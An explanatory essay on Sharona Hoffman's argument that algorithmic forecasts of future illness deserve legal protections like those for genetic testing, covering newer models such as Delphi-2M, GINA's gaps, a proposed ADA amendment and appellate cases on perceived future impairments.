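# Sharona Hoffman on Regulating Predictions of Future Illness: Lessons from Genetic Testing

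## The 2019 article and the two kinds of health prediction it compares

Predictive health analytics uses computer algorithms and data about a person to estimate which illnesses they are likely to develop. In *What Genetic Testing Teaches About Predictive Health Analytics Regulation* (2019), the legal scholar Sharona Hoffman argues that forecasts made years or decades ahead carry much the same dangers as genetic tests: distress, loss of privacy, discrimination and error. Genetic testing led to a long public debate and a body of law, while algorithmic forecasts have led to far less of either. She wants policymakers to give these forecasts the same care.

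Hoffman's main precedent is the Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008 (GINA), a US law that bars health insurers and employers from discriminating based on genetic information. To address discrimination, she proposes amending the Americans with Disabilities Act of 1990 (ADA), the main US law against disability discrimination, to protect people whom others expect to fall ill, rather than extending GINA. She also asks for wider medical privacy rules, checks on the quality of models, and counselling for patients.

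Hoffman, a professor of law and of bioethics at Case Western Reserve University, had been making parts of this case for over a decade. In 2007 she and the computer scientist Andy Podgurski argued in the *Boston College Law Review* that federal medical privacy rules should bind more organisations, and she argued this again in a 2016 book on electronic health records. She first proposed the ADA amendment in a 2017 article in the *Hastings Law Journal* and developed it in a 2018 book chapter on "big data" and discrimination. The 2019 article combines these proposals in a single argument based on the comparison with genetic testing.

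Hoffman also made her case in an essay for general readers in September 2019, shortly before the law review published the full version. *Artificial intelligence in medicine raises legal and ethical concerns* (2019) repeats her privacy, ADA and counselling proposals but omits her call for a right to sue over privacy breaches. It adds the practical worry that a forecast could one day sit in a patient's electronic record, where dozens or even hundreds of clinicians and administrators might see it. Patients also often authorize access to that record when they apply for a job or life insurance.

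### How a model turns past records into a forecast

A predictive model is built from past cases with recorded facts and outcomes. Hoffman gives the example of tumour images that scientists have labelled as cancerous or benign. The computer finds patterns that distinguish the two groups, then uses them to classify unlabelled images. Forecasting illness works the same way, except that the label describes a later event. The input might be a patient's full record at age 50, and the label might be whether the patient had a heart attack before 60.

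During training, the algorithm estimates each past patient's risk, compares the estimate with what happened, and adjusts its internal weights to reduce the error. It repeats this over the whole dataset many times. The result is in effect a long formula that turns a new person's data into a risk score, such as a 12% chance of heart disease within ten years. The score reflects how often people with similar data later became ill, not any disease found in that person.

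Hospitals already use such scores for short-term purposes, such as identifying patients who are likely to return with complications soon after discharge. Hoffman focuses instead on what she calls "long-term predictive health analytics", the forecasting of illnesses that may be years or decades away. She chose this subject partly because lawyers and ethicists had written little about it, and partly because such forecasting resembles genetic testing. A warning of dementia in twenty years, like a genetic test result, concerns someone who is still well. There may be nothing to treat, yet employers, lenders and life insurers all have a financial interest in knowing. Hoffman accepts that some long-range warnings do good, since a person at high risk of heart disease can take drugs, exercise and eat better.

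Hoffman does not say how many years ahead a prediction must reach to count as long-term, and several of her examples concern the near future. She cites work that used health records and insurance claims to predict depression or diabetes complications up to a year ahead. She also describes Facebook's system for detecting suicidal intent, which scored users' posts from zero to one and led the company to contact the police at least 3,500 times in 2018. That system made predictions about the next few hours, so it has little in common with a test for a disease of old age. It does support her point that a prediction can hurt the person it concerns, because a badly handled police visit can end in violence.

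### The examples of 2019

The best-known study Hoffman collected came from Google and its health subsidiary Verily. In 2018 their researchers trained a model on data from nearly 300,000 patients to analyze photographs of the retina, the lining at the back of the eye. From the image alone, the model estimated a patient's age, sex, smoking status and systolic blood pressure, all known risk factors for heart disease. It also estimated heart risk directly. The researchers wanted larger datasets before anyone relied on the result.

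A program from IBM researchers analysed speech for signs such as a loss of coherent meaning between phrases and less use of possessive pronouns. It predicted, with a reported accuracy of 83%, which high-risk patients would develop psychosis. Another team analysed the Facebook posts of close to 1,200 consenting users and found language that preceded a diagnosis of depression.

The longest-range prediction on her list, at twenty years, comes from a study of 12,317 people first examined between the ages of 50 and 73. The study linked damage to the small blood vessels of the retina with higher rates of later cognitive decline. This is a statistical association across a group, not a score for an individual. As of 2019, then, predicting an individual's health decades ahead was more a subject of research than a product.

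Companies were already selling doctors and insurers shorter-range scores that rated how likely a patient was to become addicted to opioids or to overdose. LexisNexis, a large data company, built risk scores from insurance claims, electronic health records, housing information and records of a patient's family and social ties. Hoffman notes that it did not ask patients and that the law did not require it to.

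LexisNexis is a data broker, a company that gathers and sells personal information. Brokers draw on public records, surveys, shop loyalty cards, social media, magazine subscription lists, fitness devices and internet searches. Their customers have included health systems. Carolinas HealthCare, now Atrium Health, bought consumer data to find high-risk patients, reasoning that card purchases show who smokes, who buys healthy food and who refills prescriptions. The University of Pittsburgh Medical Center used similar household data and concluded that people who earned under $50,000 and had no children at home were more likely to go to an emergency room than to a doctor's office. None of this data looks medical when a shop or a county office first records it, which is one reason federal medical privacy rules mostly don't cover it.

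### What the models do now

The 2019 examples each dealt with one condition or a few related ones, while newer models cover most of the diseases in the diagnostic manual at once. *Medical history predicts phenome-wide disease onset* (2025) reported a neural network trained on the health records of 502,489 participants in the UK Biobank, a large British research cohort. The network estimated risk for 1,741 diseases and predicted 1,546 of them better than basic demographic information did.

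Delphi-2M, which a European team published in *Nature* in September 2025, went further by adding time. Shmatko, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers*, adapted the design behind chatbots to use diagnoses instead of words. The model represents a person's life as a sequence of events, each with an age attached, alongside sex, body mass, smoking and drinking. From that sequence it calculates a daily rate for each of 1,256 diagnoses and for death. If the rate for one disease stays at λ for t days, the chance of that disease within the period is 1 − e^(−λt), so a rate of 0.00003 a day means about a 1.1% chance over a year. The program can also simulate decades of one possible future by repeatedly drawing a next event and its date at random from these rates, adding the event to the record and recalculating the rates.

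The team trained Delphi-2M on 402,799 UK Biobank participants and tested it on another 100,639. They measured accuracy by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that the model assigns a higher risk to a person who later develops a disease than to one who does not. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. Among people of the same sex and similar age, the model's AUC averaged about 0.76 across diseases when it predicted the next diagnosis, and 0.70 when it predicted diagnoses ten years ahead. The researchers then ran the unchanged model on the records of 1.93 million Danes, where its AUC averaged 0.67, versus 0.69 in a comparable British test.

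These scores are useful for a single tool that covers so much. Shmatko and colleagues found it about as good on heart disease and dementia as the risk calculators doctors already use, though it did worse on diabetes than one routine blood test. The headline figure of twenty years should be read more cautiously. When the team simulated futures for some 63,600 people from the age of 60, about 17% of the predicted diagnoses were right in the first year and fewer than 14% were right twenty years on. Predictions from age and sex alone were right 12% to 13% of the time. Twenty years out, the model can describe the future of a population well, but it adds rather little to what age and sex can predict about one person.

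Accuracy also varies by disease. Scientific American's *New AI Tool Predicts Which of 1,000 Diseases Someone May Develop* reports that the model did best on conditions with a predictable course, such as some cancers. CORDIS, the European Commission's research news service, describes it as less reliable for mental health disorders. This is a problem for the people Hoffman worries about, because a forecast of mental illness is among those most likely to lead to someone losing a job.

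Delphi-2M is one of a growing number of models that learn from sequences of health events and generate whole timelines. *Medical world models in healthcare* (2026) groups it with Foresight, ETHOS and CoMET. Other researchers have looked for the same breadth in a single test. *AnyECG* (2026) describes a model that links heart tracings to 1,172 diseases, many of them unrelated to the heart, and shows some potential for predicting when new ones will begin.

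The most substantial successor so far is Aladynoulli, from Dana-Farber Cancer Institute and Mass General Brigham in Boston, published in *Nature* in 2026. It covers 348 diseases and, unlike Delphi-2M, combines diagnoses with inherited genetic risk. Mass General Brigham's *A New Model Reveals Hidden Disease Signatures and Predicts Health Outcomes* explains that the model summarizes each medical history as a mix of 21 "signatures", which are groups of illnesses that tend to occur together. The researchers applied it to 427,239 people in the UK Biobank, 208,263 in the American All of Us cohort and 48,069 patients of Mass General Brigham, with up to 52 years of follow-up.

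ASCO AI in Oncology's *Bayesian Framework Integrates Health Records and Genetics to Predict Risk* (2026) reports an AUC of 0.782 for Aladynoulli in predicting breast cancer within one year, against 0.549 for the Gail model, a long-established questionnaire-based calculator. The gap is large, but one-year forecasts favor any model that uses recent records, since some of the patients will already have been on their way to a diagnosis. The ten-year results are more relevant to Hoffman's subject. Dana-Farber's *Clinical Risk-Assessment Model Predicts Future Diseases Based on Existing Patient Data* reports that Aladynoulli was more accurate over that period than three standard calculators of cardiovascular risk. Its developers are still looking for ways to bring it into clinical practice.

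Researchers can now make the kind of forecasts that Hoffman described as coming. These are far broader than the ones she could cite, though only modestly precise over the long run. Two features of Delphi-2M still make her concern more pressing. It needs only a list of diagnoses and a few facts about habits, which insurers and many others already hold. It also has only 2.2 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards, so almost anyone could afford to run something similar. Shmatko and colleagues suggest that such models could inform insurers and policymakers, and remark that these uses require less regulation than treatment decisions do. They have in mind totals for planning, such as the expected burden of disease in a region, but the model produces those totals by adding up forecasts for individuals.

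### Genetic testing and the law it produced

A predictive genetic test checks a healthy person's DNA for variants that raise the risk of later disease. Genetic testing began with prenatal tests in the late 1960s, when scientists learned to detect Down syndrome from the fluid around the fetus. Prediction for adults drew public attention after 1990, when the geneticist Mary-Claire King linked a gene now called BRCA1 to breast and ovarian cancer. Doctors can now test for Huntington's disease, early-onset familial Alzheimer's disease and a range of cancers. For most of these, a positive result means the disease is more likely but not certain. Hoffman puts a woman's chance of developing breast cancer by age seventy at 55% to 65% if she has a BRCA1 mutation.

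States acted first, with laws in the 1970s that protected carriers of the sickle cell trait. In 1991 Wisconsin became the first state to pass a general ban on employers requiring genetic tests or penalising workers who had taken one. Most other states followed, though their rules varied considerably. Federal protection remained limited. A 1996 statute barred group health plans from charging one member more because of genetic information, but they could still raise the price for the whole group, and people who bought their own insurance had no such protection. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces federal employment discrimination law, interpreted the ADA as already covering workers rejected because of a genetic predisposition. No court had confirmed this interpretation, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of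 2008 (GINA)* (2015).

Congress considered bills for thirteen years before President George W. Bush signed GINA on 21 May 2008. It acted more in response to public fear than to lawsuits, of which there had been few. An advisory committee to the health secretary had learned that 68% of Americans worried about who would have access to their genetic information, and that 31% said the worry would keep them from taking a test. Congress legislated before the harm was common, which matters for Hoffman's use of the precedent because critics can say of algorithmic forecasts, too, that proven cases of discrimination are scarce.

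Title I of the Act covers health insurance. Insurers may not use genetic information to set a group's premiums, or to refuse an individual, charge that person more or exclude a condition from cover. They may not demand a genetic test, and they may not collect genetic information to decide whom to insure and at what price. Title II covers employment and applies to governments, unions, employment agencies and private employers with fifteen or more employees. It forbids them to use genetic information in hiring, firing, job assignments or promotions, or to request, require or buy it. There are exceptions to the ban on acquiring information, such as when a manager overhears talk of a parent's illness or reads about it in a newspaper, but the exception for published material does not cover employers who search it for genetic information.

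Whether the Act applies depends on its definition of "genetic information", which covers a person's own genetic tests, the genetic tests of relatives, and diseases that have appeared in relatives. A test counts as genetic if it analyzes a person's DNA, RNA, chromosomes, proteins or metabolites and detects a genotype, a mutation or a chromosomal change. Under the regulations, a cholesterol test is not a genetic test, because it detects no mutation.

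The Act does not cover life, disability or long-term care insurers. When the health department widened the ban on using genetic information in underwriting in 2013, it again exempted long-term care insurers, whose policies pay for nursing homes and help at home. Title II does not apply to small employers. The Act also gives no protection against discrimination over a disease that has already appeared, even a wholly genetic one such as cystic fibrosis. *The Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008* (Sarata, 2008) gives three reasons for this last exclusion: health insurers at that time priced policies on existing illness, many people thought it unfair to protect patients with genetic diseases and not others, and the ADA seemed to protect sick employees already.

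Hoffman acknowledges that GINA has many critics and does not defend its details. She cites it to show that legislators once anticipated a predictive technology, judged that it could do both good and harm, and wrote a law. But its definition of genetic information makes the law narrow. If an employer learns that a job applicant's father had a heart attack at 45, that is genetic information, and the employer may not act on it. If the employer instead uses the applicant's own diagnoses and shopping, in the form of a purchased score that shows a high risk of a heart attack, GINA does not apply. A forecast from Aladynoulli would fall between the two, since it rests partly on DNA analysis and the applicant could argue that it reveals the result of a genetic test.

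## How far the comparison with genetic testing holds

The gap in GINA matters only if algorithmic forecasts can do the kind of harm that Congress feared from genetic tests. Hoffman argues that they can. Her case is strongest on accuracy, where algorithms can fail in more ways than genetic tests. The evidence on psychological harm is less alarming than she suggests, and there is little direct evidence that either technology has led to discrimination.

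### Accuracy

A genetic test can mislead people even when the laboratory makes no mistake. A woman who learns that she has no BRCA1 or BRCA2 mutation may think she is safe and stop having mammograms, although only 5% to 10% of breast and ovarian cancers are hereditary. A woman with a BRCA1 mutation may think cancer is certain, when it is only more likely than not. Many tests also detect only some of the mutations that cause a disease, because scientists have not found the others or because a fuller test would cost too much. Hoffman accepts that a woman who understands her odds could reasonably decide for or against having her breasts removed as a precaution. She worries about patients and doctors who make such decisions while overestimating how much they can learn from the test.

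People can misread an algorithm's risk score in the same way, but the score itself may also be wrong. One cause is errors or gaps in past patients' records, which distort what the model learns. For example, if clinics often failed to record depression, the model will count many depressed patients as healthy.

A model can also become outdated, because it reflects how illness developed under past habits and treatments. Hoffman's examples are the spread of vaping and a jump in the number of unvaccinated children. Long-range forecasts are especially prone to this problem, because researchers need patients whose records began at least twenty years ago to check a twenty-year prediction, and medicine has changed since then.

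Overfitting happens when a model learns coincidences in its training data along with real patterns. The risk is greatest when a complex model is trained on few cases. Suppose a small set of records includes thirty people who developed dementia, most of whom happened to live at even-numbered addresses. A flexible model may treat an even-numbered address as a sign of risk. It will then predict dementia well for the people in those records but badly for everyone else.

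The training data may also come from an unrepresentative group. A model trained on data from a hospital with mostly wealthy patients may not work for poor ones. Hoffman cites scholars who found that racial minorities, immigrants and people on low incomes are often missing from health records, partly because they lack insurance. Many of the same people are missing from internet and credit card data, so adding those sources does not make the data representative. Data brokers also use criminal records and voter registration, and Hoffman warns that models using these could label some minorities as high-risk patients too often.

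These faults are hard to spot because even programmers often cannot explain how a complex model reaches its results. A second laboratory can repeat a genetic test within weeks, but the only way to confirm a twenty-year forecast about one person is to wait. Researchers can still test a model on a new population. Delphi-2M lost little accuracy when its developers applied it to Danish instead of British records, which suggests that it had not badly overfitted. But Denmark resembles Britain in wealth and health care, so this is weak evidence about how such a model would perform for uninsured Americans.

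Even a model with none of these faults will wrongly flag many people when a disease is rare. In an invented example that does not come from Hoffman, a model screens 10,000 people, 2% of whom will develop a disease within ten years. It correctly flags 80% of those people and wrongly flags 10% of the rest.

| | Fall ill | Stay well | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 160 | 980 | 1,140 |
| Not flagged | 40 | 8,820 | 8,860 |
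| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

Of the 1,140 people flagged, 160 fall ill, or 14%. Let p be the share of people who will fall ill, s the share of those people the model catches, and f the share of healthy people it wrongly flags. The chance that a flagged person falls ill is sp / (sp + f(1 − p)), which here is 0.016 / 0.114. This chance is low mainly because the disease is rare. If the disease affected 20% of people, with the same s and f, two-thirds of those flagged would fall ill.

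A company could advertise this model as 90% accurate, since its predictions are correct for 8,980 of the 10,000 people. A rule that predicted good health for everyone would be correct for 9,800.

Whether the 980 false alarms count as errors depends on how people use the algorithm's flags. Hoffman writes that algorithms will often falsely indicate a future illness. But if a flag means a 14% risk, compared with 2% for the average person, it is accurate for the flagged group as a whole, and a doctor could sensibly use it to offer a cheap scan. An employer who treated it as a diagnosis and rejected everyone flagged would turn away 980 people who would have stayed well to avoid 160 who would not. A BRCA1 mutation is a stronger predictor, since more than half of women who have one develop breast cancer by age 70. So for uncommon diseases, rejecting people over an algorithm's flag can be even harder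 to defend than rejecting them over a strong genetic test, which supports Hoffman's case for protecting them.

### Psychological harm

Hoffman describes some severe reactions to genetic testing. People who learn that they are at risk of a deadly disease may become depressed or suicidal, lose interest in their careers, or decide against marriage and children. Good news can also be distressing, because people who have planned their lives around a family illness may feel lost when they learn that they will escape it, or guilty towards relatives who will not.

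Hoffman is especially concerned about children. The American Society of Human Genetics advises against testing them for adult-onset diseases when no screening or treatment would help. Parents may treat a child with a mutation as more precious than the others, or invest less in a child they expect to die young. She admits that families with a hereditary disease often make guesses about their children even without a test, and suffer some of the same strain.

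Hoffman writes that algorithmic forecasts can be just as traumatic as genetic test results, and that forecasts about children are just as troubling. Her footnotes on the harms, such as depression, suicide and disrupted family life, refer back to her discussion of genetic testing, so here she uses the analogy in place of evidence.

The best-known trial of giving people such news is more reassuring. In the REVEAL study, Robert Green and colleagues tested 162 healthy adults, each with a parent who had Alzheimer's disease, for a variant of the APOE gene that raises the risk of the disease. They chose at random who would learn their result, then measured anxiety, depression and distress over the next year. The main results, published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2009, showed no significant difference between those who learned their result and those who did not. This was true even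 of people who learned that they carried the variant, although they felt more distress about the test than people who learned that they did not carry it. Participants who were very distressed before the test were more likely to have emotional difficulties afterwards.

REVEAL weakens the claim that a frightening forecast usually does lasting damage. But its participants had volunteered, knew what the test was for, and received the result from a trained professional, so the study offers little reassurance about people who have none of these advantages. Hoffman's most original worry is about such people. Someone might learn of a predicted decline from an advertisement for memory products, without knowing that anyone had assessed them and with no doctor to explain how uncertain the forecast was. She recalls that the retailer Target inferred from a teenager's purchases that she was pregnant and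 sent her advertisements for baby goods, which her father saw before he knew about the pregnancy.

Some of the harms Hoffman describes do not depend on the patient's feelings, and the patient may never learn why they happened. Doctors may refuse pain medication to someone whom a model rates as a likely addict. They may treat a competent patient as confused because of a dementia prediction, or steer expensive patients away from their practices.

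### Discrimination

Hoffman concedes in a footnote that there was little evidence of genetic discrimination when Congress passed GINA. She cites *Preempting Discrimination* (2010), in which the legal scholar Jessica Roberts examined the record closely and found three federal cases from before the Act. Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory had tested the blood and urine of prospective employees for syphilis, sickle cell and pregnancy, allegedly without telling them. The Burlington Northern railway had secretly tested workers with carpal tunnel syndrome for a genetic predisposition to it. Each employer paid $2.2 million to settle. The third case concerned Terri Sergeant, a manager at an insurance company who lost her job after a diagnosis of a genetic lung disorder.

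Supporters of GINA also collected personal stories, but Roberts points out that many involved people who already had a genetic disease, whom the Act does not protect. Opponents concluded from this limited evidence that the law was unnecessary, while supporters wanted to act before genetic discrimination became common.

Complaints have stayed rare since then. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC, 2025) received 201 charges, or formal complaints, under GINA in the 2010 fiscal year and 361 in 2023, when it received about eighty times as many charges of disability discrimination (29,160). The EEOC's *Genetic Information Non-Discrimination Act (GINA) Charge Data* (2021) lists between 206 and 238 GINA charges a year from 2016 to 2019, then 440 in 2020, which was still only 0.65% of all charges. Of the GINA charges the agency closed in 2020, about 31% ended in the worker's favour or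 with a finding that the complaint had merit, up from 13% in 2019.

The agency seldom takes these complaints to court. Resourceful Finance Pro's *EEOC Recovered Nearly $700M, Prevailed in 97% of Cases in FY 2024* reports that 1.8% of the EEOC's 111 lawsuits in fiscal year 2024, or two, included a GINA claim. According to the EEOC's *Office of General Counsel Fiscal Year 2025 Annual Report*, none of the 94 suits it filed the following year included one.

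The GINA cases that the EEOC highlights are about family medical history, not DNA tests. Dollar General paid $1 million in 2023 to settle a suit over hiring at an Alabama distribution center, where it had required applicants to say whether their relatives had had cancer, diabetes or heart disease. It had also withdrawn job offers, but because of applicants' own blood pressure and eyesight. Factor One Source Pharmacy paid $515,000 in 2024 after asking applicants about haemophilia in their families. It wanted to hire people who would buy expensive medicines from it, whereas Congress had been concerned about employers rejecting people because of their genetic risk.

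These numbers do not show whether GINA was needed. As Roberts foresaw, if genetic discrimination never becomes common, nobody will be able to tell whether the law prevented it or was unnecessary. The numbers are even less useful for judging algorithms, because a job applicant knows when a medical examiner asks about her father's heart but has no way of knowing that an employer bought a score. Some supporters of GINA argued similarly that genetic discrimination could be hidden. Roberts replied that a ban cannot help people who never learn they were discriminated against, and her reply applies equally to a ban on discrimination based on algorithmic forecasts.

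There is some evidence that employers buy health predictions, but it does not show them using the predictions against workers. The main example comes from a draft of Hoffman's book chapter, *Big Data and the Americans with Disabilities Act* (Hoffman, 2017). It cites press reports that Walmart hired the company Castlight to identify workers who had back problems or were likely to become pregnant, with the stated purpose of giving them health advice. Hoffman remarks that employers could also use such information to discriminate, but she does not claim that Walmart did.

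The rest of her evidence concerns employers' reasons to discriminate and their access to health information. Employers want to avoid absences and high insurance costs, and some already reject smokers and obese applicants because they expect them to fall ill. In a 2016 survey, 83% of firms with at least 200 workers and health benefits also ran wellness programs, which routinely ask about workers' health. Data brokers sell lists of people with depression, dementia and other conditions. This evidence makes discrimination plausible but does not show how often it happens.

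An employer's motive also depends on how far off the predicted condition is. A company gains little by rejecting someone who may develop dementia in twenty years, because most new employees will have left by then. It has much more reason to care about back trouble or pregnancy in the next year or two. Hoffman's subject is long-range forecasts, and life insurers, long-term care insurers and mortgage lenders have the strongest interest in those because their commitments can last for decades. Most of her evidence, however, concerns employers.

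### Where the two technologies differ

The most important difference is that a genetic test requires a sample from the body, which people can usually refuse to give, while an algorithm requires only data that someone has already collected. Lawrence Berkeley could test applicants secretly only because it already had their blood and urine. With an algorithm, a company can assess thousands of people who never hear about it, which strengthens Hoffman's case.

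This difference also weakens one of the original arguments for GINA, that fear of discrimination kept people away from useful tests and medical research. Roberts cites a study in which a third of women offered a genetic test related to breast cancer declined it because of possible discrimination. People cannot decline a forecast they do not know about, but they might hide facts from their doctors, as one woman with a BRCA1 mutation told a federal advisory committee she had done.

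Forecasts can also change as a person ages, receives a diagnosis or changes their smoking habits. A genetic test result usually stays the same for life, although scientists may reinterpret it. Changing forecasts are good for people who can lower their risk, but a data broker may keep an old score after it becomes inaccurate. They also complicate the moral comparison, because nobody chooses their genes, while a forecast of heart disease may partly reflect smoking. People who think it is fair for employers to turn away smokers will find the analogy with genetic discrimination less convincing.

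The comparison is weakest for the effects on relatives. A genetic result can reveal something about a person's parents, siblings and children. Roberts describes a breast cancer survivor who avoided testing because the result might count against her daughter. A forecast that uses a person's own diagnoses and purchases reveals much less about the family, so it should cause less of the guilt and strain that Hoffman describes. Forecasts can still involve relatives, since the LexisNexis scores drew partly on records of patients' family ties.

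### Why genetics drew more scrutiny

Nicolas Terry, who reviewed Hoffman's article in August 2019 for Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, attributes the uneven response largely to who did the work. The Human Genome Project, the thirteen-year effort to read human DNA, was publicly funded and included a research program on its ethical, legal and social implications. In the United States, private companies such as Verily and IBM were developing most predictive health analytics, without a similar program. Terry adds that the decoding of human genes was big news, while health forecasts tended to be overshadowed by broader and often gloomy predictions about artificial intelligence and the future of humanity or of work.

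Genetics also had a worse history. Roberts notes that in GINA's findings Congress cited state laws, beginning with Indiana's in 1907, providing for the sterilization of people with supposed genetic defects. Congress also cited the compulsory screening of Black Americans for sickle cell anaemia in the 1970s. Legislators could see what governments had already done with ideas about heredity, but there was no comparable record for scores from insurance claims and shopping data.

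Terry's explanation fits the companies in Hoffman's article better than it fits the newest models. Academic and hospital researchers built Delphi-2M and Aladynoulli, mostly with data from volunteers in large research cohorts. The funders of such projects could pay for research on their social effects, as the funders of the genome project did. This approach would still leave out the data brokers who sell risk scores to doctors and insurers.

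## A ban on discrimination over predicted illness

A data broker can legally sell an employer a score that forecasts a job applicant's health. If the employer rejects the applicant because of that score, it usually breaks no federal discrimination law, because the ADA covers only illnesses that people have, have had or seem to have now. Hoffman's amendment is meant to ban discrimination based on such predictions.

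### The ADA's definition and Hoffman's amendment

Under the ADA, a person has a disability if a physical or mental impairment substantially limits a major life activity, if they have a record of such an impairment, or if others regard them as having one. The "regarded as" provision can protect someone in perfect health, even if the employer doesn't think the supposed impairment limits them at all. It excludes only impairments that are minor and are expected to last six months or less.

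The employer must still believe that the impairment exists. Hoffman pointed out in an essay for the law blog Balkinization (2018) that the wording concerns only what employers think about workers' current or past health. An employer breaks the law by rejecting a qualified applicant in the mistaken belief that she has heart disease, but not if it knows she is well and rejects her because it expects her to develop the disease at 60.

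Hoffman would extend the "regarded as" provision to people who "are perceived as likely to develop physical or mental impairments in the future". A plaintiff would only have to show that the employer was worried about a lasting impairment, not that it expected one serious enough to count as a disability. The same definition applies throughout the ADA, so the change would also bind public services and many private businesses, including banks and private colleges. The wording doesn't mention algorithms, so a manager who guessed at an applicant's future health from her appearance would also be breaking the law.

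In her earlier book chapter, Hoffman paired the amendment with a duty of disclosure to help people who would otherwise never learn of the discrimination. Employers would have to tell applicants and workers in writing if they planned to obtain health-related data other than through ordinary medical examinations and questions. Public services and private businesses would have similar duties.

Even with this notice, a plaintiff would have to prove that the employer mined data or used a data broker, that it found information predicting her health, and that it acted against her because of that information. Hoffman concedes that this may be "extremely difficult if not impossible" for many plaintiffs. She says this to reassure readers who fear a flood of lawsuits, but it also suggests that many victims would lose. An applicant would learn from the notice that the employer planned to collect data,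 but not what her score was or whether it affected the employer's decision. Hoffman's 2019 recommendations for the ADA repeat the ban but omit the disclosure duty, which makes the ban harder to enforce.

### A rejected applicant under present law and under the amendment

Suppose a healthy woman of 45 applies to manage a warehouse. The employer buys a score from a data broker whose model uses only her purchases, such as cigarettes and fast food. The model gives her a 30% chance of heart disease within ten years, and the employer rejects her to avoid the cost of insuring her.

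She has no claim under the ADA today because she has no impairment and no record of one, and the employer knows she is well. GINA does not help either, because her shopping history is not genetic information.

Hoffman's amendment is meant to protect this applicant, but the word "likely" could exclude her. If a court took it to mean "more likely than not", the employer could say it thought she would probably stay healthy. Few long-range forecasts put an individual's risk of illness as high as 50%. Elsewhere in the chapter, Hoffman describes the protected group more loosely, as people thought to be at risk of a later impairment. Congress could avoid the dispute by putting "at risk" in the statute.

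Now suppose the model also uses the fact that her father had a heart attack at 45. Hoffman writes that GINA would not cover algorithmic forecasts because they are not based on genetic tests or family histories. That reason does not apply here, and GINA forbids the employer to buy or use family history. But the employer may have received only a score. The applicant would argue that it bought family history in processed form, and the employer would reply that it learned nothing about her father from the score. GINA's definition does not clearly settle the dispute. The applicant's claim would be stronger if the broker listed the model's inputs or gave reasons for each score. Hoffman's statement is therefore right about models that use only purchases, but too broad for models built on medical records, which often include family history.

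Taking family history out of the model might not solve the problem. Prince and Schwarcz (2020) warn of "proxy discrimination", in which a model uses permitted data that stand in for a forbidden trait. They expect this to be a growing problem for laws that restrict the use of predictive traits, including genetics and disability. In the warehouse case, the model might use purchase data showing that the applicant buys heart medicine for an elderly parent. The employer would get much the same forecast without anyone entering a relative's diagnosis.

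The applicant could have a stronger claim if the model used her medical records. If they showed high blood pressure and the employer rejected her because of it, she could argue that the employer acted on an impairment she already has. Current law may therefore protect her better against a forecast based on medical records than against one based on grocery purchases. There is no good reason for that difference, and Hoffman's amendment would largely remove it.

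Genetic forecasts now look much like algorithmic ones. *Polygenic disease risk scoring and genetic non-discrimination* (Park, Baruch and Cohen, 2026) describes how genetics has become a science of probabilities since Congress passed GINA, with individual risk estimates drawn from studies of large populations. This supports Hoffman's objection to genetic exceptionalism, the view that genetic information is special and needs different rules from other health data. Two applicants could have the same estimated risk of heart disease, but GINA would protect only the one whose risk was estimated from DNA, not the one whose risk was estimated from shopping data.

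### What the courts have decided

Federal appeals courts read the current ADA much as Hoffman does. The clearest decision is the Seventh Circuit's *Shell v. Burlington Northern Santa Fe Railway Co.* (2019). Ronald Shell had worked at a Chicago rail yard for 33 years, including as a crane operator, when the railroad BNSF took over its operations and invited the workers to apply for new jobs. BNSF offered Shell a job on the condition that he pass a medical evaluation. He described his health as very good, but his body-mass index was 47.5, and BNSF did not hire anyone with an index of 40 or more for jobs around heavy equipment. The company feared that he would develop sleep apnea, diabetes or heart disease and suddenly lose consciousness at work.

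Shell could not base his claim on his weight, because the same court had recently held that obesity is an impairment only if an underlying physiological disorder causes it. He based it instead on the illnesses that BNSF feared he would develop. The court accepted that these illnesses were impairments but ruled against him because BNSF did not believe that he had any of them yet. It relied mainly on the word "having" in the phrase "regarded as having such an impairment", and reasoned that an impairment that does not exist yet can be neither actual nor perceived.

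The Seventh Circuit also rejected the EEOC's long-standing view that the ADA already protects some people at risk. In its manual, the agency gave the example of an employer that withdraws a job offer after learning that the applicant is genetically susceptible to colon cancer. The court found no basis for this view in the statute and noted that the EEOC says in other guidance that a predisposition to illness is not an impairment. Hoffman's amendment would reverse the result on this point, though Shell might still have lost on other grounds.

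The Eighth Circuit had reached the same conclusion in 2016 in *Morriss v. BNSF Railway Company*, after the railroad rejected another applicant for having a body mass index above 40. In *EEOC v. STME* (2019), the Eleventh Circuit considered the case of Kimberly Lowe, a massage therapist who planned to visit her sister in Ghana. The owner of the business fired her three days before the trip because he feared that she would catch Ebola and infect clients and staff. The court held that the ADA does not protect a healthy person whose employer thinks she may become ill later.

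The Ninth Circuit's *EEOC v. BNSF Railway Co.* (2018) differs from these cases because the applicant won. BNSF had asked him to pay for a scan of his back before it would confirm a job offer, and the court found that the railroad had treated him as already having a back impairment. The opinion says that the employer must perceive a current impairment, but both sides had agreed on that point, as the Seventh Circuit acknowledged when it cited the case. The Ninth Circuit thought this reading matched the statute, but it did not have to choose between competing arguments, so the case supports BNSF's position less strongly than *Shell* or *Morriss* does.

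*Darby v. Childvine* (2020) shows how a genetic risk can bring a person under the ADA's protection. Sherryl Darby lost her job shortly after having both breasts removed. She had told her employer that she had breast cancer, but she turned out to have a BRCA1 mutation and abnormal cells, not cancer. A district court dismissed her case, reasoning that if the ADA covered conditions that might lead to disability, it would cover every employee. The Sixth Circuit reversed because she had plausibly alleged that her condition already limited normal cell growth. It agreed, though, that a mutation that merely predisposes someone to cancer is not a disability.

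The Sixth Circuit drew on *Bragdon v. Abbott*, in which the Supreme Court held that HIV infection is an impairment from the start because it immediately damages blood cells. A person predicted to become ill might use the same argument, but only if a doctor has found something abnormal in her body, because a risk score is not itself a physical change.

Courts have mostly followed *STME* since 2020. According to *Anticipating Disability*, an article in the *California Law Review*, several workers sued their employers during the COVID-19 pandemic for treating them as disabled because they might have been exposed to the virus or were unvaccinated. Courts generally asked whether the employer thought the worker had a disability at the time.

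*Anticipating Disability* argues that these courts have misread the statute. Under the Dictionary Act, a federal law on how to read statutes, words in the present tense include the future unless the context indicates otherwise. The article also points out that "such an impairment" appears in the part of the definition about people with a record of impairment. If the phrase always meant a current impairment, that part would add nothing. And Congress wanted to stop employers from acting on fears and stereotypes about disability, which they can do before anyone is ill.

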